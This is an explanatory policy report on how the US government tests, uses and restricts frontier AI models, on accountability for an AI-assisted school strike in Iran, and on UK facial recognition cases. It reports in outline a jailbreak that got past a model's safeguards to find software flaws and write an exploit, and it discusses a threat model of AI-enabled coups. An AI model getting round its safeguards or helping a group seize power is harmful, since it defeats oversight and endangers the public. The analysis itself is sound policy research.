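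When one agency tests a model, other agencies that need it may still lack access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, in April 2026, CAISI was testing Anthropic's first Mythos model while CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, had no access to it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but CISA couldn't use it to search those networks for flaws.

### The executive order of 2 June

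President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tried to create a regular system for testing models with strong hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities. The director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA and officials at NIST, CAISI's parent body. Agencies had 60 days to set this up.

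Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models for the tests, and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government most. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats every company alike. Even a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold, because agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners do. The partners may then use the model for weeks or months before the public can, so the government could have access much more than 30 days before public release. Some press reports instead described the 30 days as the period before general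 release.

A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA involved. If several companies use similar models to search the same widely used program, they may find the same flaw and send the program's maintainers duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. The order also told CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures are the most direct way for the public to benefit from early access, as long as maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers get models that find them just as easily.

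Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). DPA's *Trump signs executive order to give government early AI access* (2026) mentions reported pushback from AI companies.

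The signed version of the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes this as evidence that the administration is committed to a voluntary approach. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic.

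### The export control directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence, through Project Glasswing.

On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter saying it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter when lawyers began to analyse it. Reuters obtained a copy. Lutnick justified the rule by saying that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models,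 according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to an order about foreigners by switching off both models for everyone, including American customers.

The measure was meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreign spies, but it also took the model away from some of the Americans defending against them. Parts of the NSA lost access, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which test networks by attacking them with permission, had lost Mythos because they received it through Project Glasswing. It isn't clear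 how much work this interrupted.

#### The evidence behind it

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Citing public reporting, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a more serious concern that the technique gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities.

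Anthropic disputed this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it. If the result is right, the researchers' demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new. Someone might still have been able to extend the technique to more dangerous tasks, which may have been what worried officials.

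The public record doesn't show whether the government's testers missed the technique in the earlier tests or found similar ones and judged them minor. Or Lutnick may have acted without relying much on the testers, even though CAISI is part of his department. Taking part in the tests did not protect Anthropic from a sudden withdrawal.

#### The legal basis

Export controls normally apply when a company sends goods, software or technical information abroad, or shares them with a foreigner inside the country. A customer who types questions into a chatbot receives answers, but not the model's weights. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have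 had that power.

The department relied on its powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but says the department had never before used such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond what the law allows.

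#### How it ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

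In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones too, its judgement is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model.

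Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for tests and research. Some of this continued existing work. Less than a month after Trump signed an order disclaiming any approval requirement, Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

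On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, another company announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department restrict a competitor's model.

### One government in three roles

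The US government had several roles in its dealings with Anthropic in 2026. CAISI tested the company's models, the NSA used them and the Commerce Department restricted them, while the Pentagon defended its supply chain designations of the company in two lawsuits.

Combining these roles can make each work better. The NSA has secret expertise in hacking that a developer lacks, as the nuclear agency that tested Claude does in its own field. An agency that uses a model every day may also notice problems that a short test would miss. When testers find a serious danger, it helps if the government can act without waiting for the developer to agree.

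The NSA's use of Mythos shows how valuable early warning might be. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Even if the results were much less dramatic than Warner described, the agency had a chance to find weaknesses in those networks before an enemy had a comparable tool.

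#### Privileged access to dangerous abilities

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep some flaws secret. If it used an early copy of a model to find a flaw in software that both hospitals and foreign armies run, reporting the flaw would protect the hospitals, but keeping it secret would help the agency spy on the armies. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, but the June order doesn't require the NSA to report every flaw it finds. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model it receives early, but leaves the agencies and companies to write them.

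Other agencies can gain the use of models through a body that only tests them. In April, British counterparts of the NSA said they had access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That access may well have helped them defend British networks. But if an intelligence agency can use a model for its own work after a company shares it for testing, the company and the public need to know which uses go beyond testing.

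#### Leverage over a critic

A government can use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes, or to obtain concessions it couldn't get in an ordinary negotiation. Anthropic had reason to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that the export directive was a reprisal, and some evidence suggests it wasn't. The Amazon report gave officials a specific concern, they lifted the controls on Fable 5 within weeks, and they asked another developer to limit its release. But whatever the government's motive, the directive gave it great bargaining power, because Anthropic was losing business every day its models were off.

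Clear rules would make misuse of this power easier to detect. Anthropic says neither companies nor governments have an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator using this scale would have to explain why it had withdrawn Fable 5 despite that score.

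#### Capture by suppliers

The proposed scale would also have the companies write the standard by which officials judge their products. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. CAISI depends on companies for models, and Anthropic has offered it computing, tools and expert staff. Testers who rely on this help may gradually adopt the companies' view of which risks matter. A government agency that relies on a model will also not want a regulator to withdraw it.

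CAISI would depend less on companies if it had more staff and computing power of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that proposed compulsory assessments before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Although they would be more independent of the companies, they would not be more independent of the agencies that buy or restrict the same models.

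### Three bills in Congress

After the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent evaluations, because voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow.

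By early December there were three major proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and what a developer must do before release.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, House Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a House Republican |
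| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards; government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards; commerce secretary can block it |

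The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards compulsory government access. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so they could examine systems that the public might never see. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. The MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory but leave the testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, which suggests that practice had moved far from the voluntary framework of June.

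The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A compute limit is much easier to check than the NSA's classified threshold, but it can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently. The July version would also have overridden some new state laws, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

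Independent testing would reduce one of the risks of combining the government's roles. If an outside organisation tests a model and gives officials only the results, officials don't need a copy with its safeguards removed. Embedded government evaluators would have much closer access, and could pass on what they learn to other agencies unless the law stops them. But outside organisations need staff with technical skills and security clearances, and may be reluctant to report problems if developers choose and pay them.

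Hashim and colleagues describe no provision in any of the bills that would let someone outside the executive branch check how agencies use the models they receive. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but they mean oversight of companies. Due process would help a developer challenge an order like the one in June, but it would do little about an agency that used a test copy for surveillance or kept a software flaw secret, because the developer might never find out and the people affected almost certainly wouldn't.

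If the SAFE AI Act passed, the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a release without the new standards and evaluations to guide the decision.

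## Why is it hard to hold anyone accountable for these arrangements?

Even if one of the three bills passed, an agency that misused a model or relied on it too heavily would still answer mainly to its own officials. Anyone else who wanted to hold it accountable would have to find out what happened, judge it against a rule and impose a consequence. Eight months after an American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, outsiders were still trying to find out what had happened.

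### The strike on the Minab school

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran. It counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, notes that by June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

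The school stood near an Iranian naval base, on land that had once been part of a military compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth about reports that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The analyst had reportedly entered it in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. The letter also cited a claim that the system contained warnings about the age of the intelligence and that staff ignored these warnings for "expediency".

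In September, Bloomberg reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack because military records still listed it as an Iranian military facility. Its sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but it did not, according to Erfan. The senators' letter claims that staff ignored a warning, which is hard to reconcile with this account unless the warning was in a different system.

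Maven could have made a recommendation without involving Claude. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as taking in some data from language models such as Claude, but its sources blame people for the mistake. Officials likewise told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Air Force Times reports that Claude had a larger role in the campaign, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that Claude did either for the school strike.

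To settle the question, an investigator would need records showing which documents Claude received about this target, what it wrote, and what officers did with the answer. If nobody asked Claude about the site, it was not involved. If Claude received only the old record and summarised it correctly, the fault was in the database or in the decision to rely on it. If Claude received the analyst's note and left it out, it made an error that may have led to deaths. The government version of Claude gives every prompt a risk score, so some record of the prompts probably exists on the Pentagon's network.

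### Who has been asked

Anthropic can't see those prompts, which is why Amodei could not tell Bloomberg in June whether Claude had played a part. News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026) reports that he said such a use would not have broken the company's limits. That is consistent with a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision, but it also means Anthropic's policy offers no standard for judging a disastrous strike that a person approved.

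Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target databases, did not directly address their flaws when Bloomberg asked, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. When The Washington Post (2026) asked about AI in March, Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment.

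The Pentagon's investigators have had the best access. They gave Central Command their findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further study. That may be true, given how long the database had been wrong. But Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, a timing unrelated to protecting military secrets. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

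Democrats in Congress have repeatedly written to ask for information. The senators wanted the full investigation and a public version by 20 July. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target, and Warren asked how the Pentagon checks targeting information that AI produces. Republicans controlled both chambers when the Democrats sent these letters, and a letter from the minority party can't force an agency to answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees. Control may change in January, after the Republicans' losses in the midterms.

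Without the Pentagon's records, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but it has no power to punish anyone or to make the United States hand over computer logs.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this kind of problem a "double black box". Classification hides national security decisions from the public and much of Congress, and AI models are hard to explain, even for the people who build them. An official who follows a model's advice may therefore be unable to say fully why the model gave it, while outsiders can't see what the official did. Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that this makes it harder to tell whether a decision was lawful or wise, and who was at fault.

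Secrecy and the opacity of language models each remove a way of dealing with the other. An inspector with clearance can ask the author of a secret report how they reached a conclusion. A language model can also give an explanation, but it may not match the calculations that produced the original answer. Outside researchers often study an opaque commercial model by giving it thousands of test cases and looking for patterns in its errors. They can't test a model on a classified network this way or see the secret documents it reads.

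*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes the obstacles that particular overseers face. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that AI helped produce an intelligence report, so they may not know which failures to investigate. Existing rules on reporting to Congress also assume separate events, such as a covert operation, but software that supports a military headquarters may run all day.

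At Minab, however, most of the failures reported so far don't depend on an unexplainable model. An analyst's note in the wrong system, for example, is easy to understand once someone discloses it. Lawfare argues that the real problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This seems right on the evidence so far, and it means secrecy has been a bigger obstacle to accountability than how any model works.

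AI can still blur responsibility by speeding up the work. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Teams work in parallel, so officers may have had much longer for each target, but Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Amodei and the retired general David Petraeus have stressed that a person makes the final decision. If that person saw only a recommendation and an old record, investigators who identified them would know who approved the strike but not who caused the mistake.

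### Trade secrets and public records

Anyone can request American government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use. It held that information can be confidential if a company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption also doesn't require a judge to weigh secrecy against the public interest. Britain's equivalent does, but British law exempts records from the intelligence agencies altogether.

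The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract shows how much these exemptions can hide. Outsiders can't tell whether it lets OpenAI inspect prompts, lets officials inspect OpenAI's work, or only provides for meetings. OpenAI's public assurance that it can detect a breach may depend on this section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, and those may contain one.

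Elsewhere in the documents, the government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as reasons for withholding descriptions of what it was buying. The government and the company can therefore each blame the other for the secrecy. Even if OpenAI gave up its claim to confidentiality, the Pentagon could keep the text classified.

### Where legal duties stop

The US Constitution restricts the government but generally not private companies, so data brokers can collect the phone locations that agencies buy. A company's promises bind the company, but they bind the government only if a contract says so. Even then, courts rarely let outsiders enforce a government contract unless the parties clearly meant to give them that right. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's models to track protesters, OpenAI could complain of a breach, but the protesters probably could not.

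The protesters could sue the government for violating their constitutional rights, but they would first need standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to. Only the government knew whether it had, and it didn't have to tell them. Even people who can prove they were targets may lose if the government persuades a judge that the case would expose state secrets.

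The families in Minab have even less chance in an American court. The law that lets people sue the United States for negligence excludes injuries abroad and injuries from combat, and the Constitution gives foreigners overseas little protection. If the families sued Palantir or Anthropic, they would need evidence from the Pentagon's records that the software had contributed to the deaths. A defence for contractors that build military equipment to government specifications might also block the claim. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The United States can prosecute its own personnel, but that leaves the decision to the government that carried out the strike.

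### Weaker checks inside government

Internal checks matter more when outsiders can't see these arrangements or sue over them, but prototype agreements avoid many of the procurement rules on competition, cost accounting and proof of prices. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to object. Congress allowed this to attract companies that would otherwise be put off by the paperwork, which is a reasonable aim for an experiment. But after a successful prototype, the Pentagon can award a much larger production contract without a new competition.

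Experimental and research contracts may also not require testing or a risk assessment, as DefenseScoop reported about the 2025 awards. Heidy Khlaaf argued that those awards needed both because the Pentagon wanted the models for critical national security work. Her objection became stronger after the military began using Claude in a war.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency whose members can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of the quorum the board needs to open new investigations. Patel considers the board a good model for overseeing AI, though she says it would need a wider mission and far more resources. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month, including the Pentagon's. Their offices kept working, but their successors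 know that a president can remove them too.

The Pentagon had specialists whose job was to check for civilians and prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. Under Hegseth, it cut the staff working on civilian harm by about 90%, according to Erfan, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists assessed the school site before the strike, though an assessment might not have saved the school, since earlier reviews had missed the change. Congress has set few rules for military AI, so the executive branch writes most of the rules and decides how many people it employs to apply them.

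### Suppliers that are hard to replace

Even after a serious error, an agency may keep a product because the agency can't work without it. According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), Claude was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems when Trump ordered agencies to drop it that removing it would take months. The military reportedly used it against Iran within hours of the order. The NSA kept Anthropic's Mythos because it lacked the chips to run the alternatives, and the NHS is keeping Palantir until 2029.

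A government that depends on an AI company can still penalise it, but doing so is slower and more expensive, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude shows. That move followed a dispute over contract terms, and there is no public case of the Pentagon dropping a frontier model because it gave bad answers. A government with several suppliers can drop one more easily. But if one company's model summarises a report and another's ranks the targets, investigators may find it harder to trace an error to either model.

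Companies depend on governments too, and may not want to risk a contract by revealing a dangerous use. An engineer who notices one may be unable to reveal it without losing a security clearance. Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies, because the companies promote military AI and warn against regulating it.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

All of these checks depend on people outside a small group still being able to refuse. Coups have needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and they have often failed because those people refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. A few government leaders with exclusive access could use it to plan a coup, hack opponents' systems and eventually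 control weapons. Leaders of an AI company could do the same, or secretly train a model to serve them and then sell it to the armed forces.

The danger depends on several conditions. The models must be able to replace large numbers of skilled people, including those who use force. The group must keep its lead long enough to act before others get comparable models. The models must obey the group, and anyone who notices the plan must be unable to stop it.

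Current arrangements don't meet all of these conditions. Several companies compete to build the best frontier model, banks and other firms got access to Mythos along with the NSA, and the June order limits the government's head start over trusted partners. But competition protects better against one company than against a government that can use every company's models. Even a short lead could matter if the group used it to disable rivals' systems or speed up its own research.

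It is harder to settle whether models should refuse orders. A model that refused to help with a coup could provide some of the protection that disobedient soldiers do, and the military's preference for fewer refusals weakens that protection. But a model that refused lawful orders from an elected government would shift power to the company that trained it. A model that refused only to help people seize power illegally would avoid much of this conflict, but it would have to recognise such a plan even if the planners split it into ordinary-looking tasks.

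If people used an AI model to take power, investigating afterwards would be little use, because they would control the investigation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop it while the outcome can still change. Other people with access to the model, and those who can read its logs, are a more important safeguard against this risk than a later court case.

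### How much secrecy is justified?

There are often good reasons for secrecy. A full account of how the military chose its targets in Iran could reveal informants, the abilities of its satellites or the signs it uses to tell a real base from a decoy. A detailed description of a classifier could help people evade it. Companies have legitimate secrets too, such as the design of an unreleased model, and they would share less with government testers if competitors could request the files.

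These reasons justify withholding some facts about an arrangement, but seldom all of them.

| Subject | What there is good reason to withhold | What could still be public |
|---|---|---|
| The Minab investigation | Intelligence sources and current targeting methods | Whether AI was involved, what kind of error occurred and what has changed |
| OpenAI's "System Oversight" section | How the safeguards work | Who may check for a breach, and what happens if they find one |
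| Tests of military AI | Weaknesses that an enemy could exploit | Whether independent testers examined the system before use |
| Surveillance programmes | Targets and technical methods | How the government interprets the law, and roughly how many people it affects |

This kind of partial disclosure has a precedent. Congress has required the government to review important rulings of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance and decide what can be released. The published versions have gaps, but Patel notes that they let the public learn how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar limit on secrecy for records of important AI decisions, under which officials could classify a record's contents but never its existence.

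Several of the gaps would remain even if every secret were justified. Protecting sources doesn't require the Pentagon to cut its civilian harm staff, leave a privacy board without a quorum or hold back a finished report until after an election. It also isn't a reason to keep the whole Minab report from people with clearance, such as members of the armed services committees.

Publishing findings would not be enough to hold anyone accountable. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other people. The investigators finished within days, but the Pentagon released only one page of findings, according to The Washington Post's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*. A lawsuit by The New York Times forced it to release the full investigation in 2023, but the Pentagon had already decided in December 2021 to punish nobody.

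## Which courts, regulators and auditors have changed an arrangement?

Courts, regulators and auditors have changed how public bodies use AI in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but some of the changes were small and others didn't last. Oversight counts as effective here if it made an agency or company change what it did with its data or model for at least a year. A fine, a new policy document or an accepted recommendation doesn't count unless somebody's conduct changes. A change hasn't lasted if the agency gets the same result from another supplier or under another law.

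The hardest part is showing that an overseer caused a change, because public bodies also drop systems that cost too much or don't work. The best evidence is a close match between the overseer's objections and the agency's changes. This test misses some successes, since an agency may abandon a plan because its lawyers expect to lose in court, and outsiders may never hear of it.

### Bridges and South Wales Police

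In December 2017, South Wales Police used live facial recognition from a marked van in a busy Cardiff shopping street while Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was there. The cameras compared each passer-by with watchlists, which are sets of photographs of people the police are looking for. The three watchlists that day had 919 entries and covered, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. NEC's software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests.

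Bridges sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, he could easily show that the surveillance affected him, because the police scanned openly and announced where they would do it.

He won mainly on the right to private life. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The force's documents allowed it to put people on a watchlist "where intelligence is required". The judges said this could cover anyone of interest to the police. The documents also set no limits on where the force could use the cameras, so individual officers were deciding whom to look for and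 where.

The same fault undermined the force's data protection assessment, which must identify the risks to people's rights and explain how the force will deal with them. The force had assumed its use of the cameras was lawful, so it had not addressed the risks of giving officers so much discretion.

Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. South Wales Police had never checked whether NEC's software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. One of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts and found that white people accounted for 98% of the correct ones and 98.5% of the false ones. But the force deleted the data on everyone who didn't trigger an alert, so it didn't know how many people from each group had walked past and couldn't compare error rates.

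NEC refused to disclose details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty. They also rejected the argument that having an officer check every match was enough, since people misidentify strangers too. A public body in this position has to test the software itself, have someone independent test it, or find a supplier that will allow a test.

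The judges declared South Wales Police's use of the technology unlawful but did not order the force to stop, because both sides had agreed that a declaration was enough. The force suspended live scanning anyway and later resumed it under new rules on watchlists and locations. It and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The laboratory reported in 2023 that differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at the settings the forces used, although Black people got more false matches at lower thresholds.

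These changes closely match the judges' objections and seem to have lasted. An ICO audit published in August 2025 gave "a high level of assurance" about the force's procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Computer Weekly noted that the published summary gave few details, so outsiders can't check much of this.

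Bridges lost, however, on his argument that scanning so many people was disproportionate. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and said it "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". They left open whether a court should count everyone affected if someone challenged a general policy rather than two particular deployments. Until a court answers that question, a force with good enough rules can scan a very large number of people.

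### British law after Bridges

Panopticon's *AI and Policing* notes that more than five years passed before the courts again considered the use of AI in public decisions. The case arose from an incident in February 2024, when the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the force's policy in court.

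In April 2026, Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their challenge to the Metropolitan Police's rules on live facial recognition. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court found that the rules did not have the defects identified in the earlier *Bridges* case. The rules specify who may go on a watchlist, and they allow live scanning only in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where there is intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be there.

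These rules still give the police a lot of discretion. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) reports that the Met divides London into hexagons and treats those with crime rates in the top quarter of each police area as hotspots. About a quarter of the hexagons will always qualify, however far crime falls. Thompson and Carlo challenged a general policy, so their case could have settled whether the number of people scanned matters. But they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the equality duty. The court also declined to consider permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

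Police use has grown quickly. By March 2026, seven more forces were adopting live facial recognition, including Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. South Wales Police may have scanned about 500,000 faces in all its 2017 and 2018 deployments. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met's pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned more than 470,000 people in six months and led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. The Met reported only one false alert but had not released the full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. SC Media also reports that the Met planned to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of the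 year. In November, 100 Met officers began a trial of handheld scanners, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

The equality duty has had mixed results. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, before the ICO audited the force, according to the regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). That is how the duty should work. But forces across the country were searching the Police National Database with an algorithm that had a known bias. The ICO complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. A regulator that relies on the police to report such problems can miss them for years.

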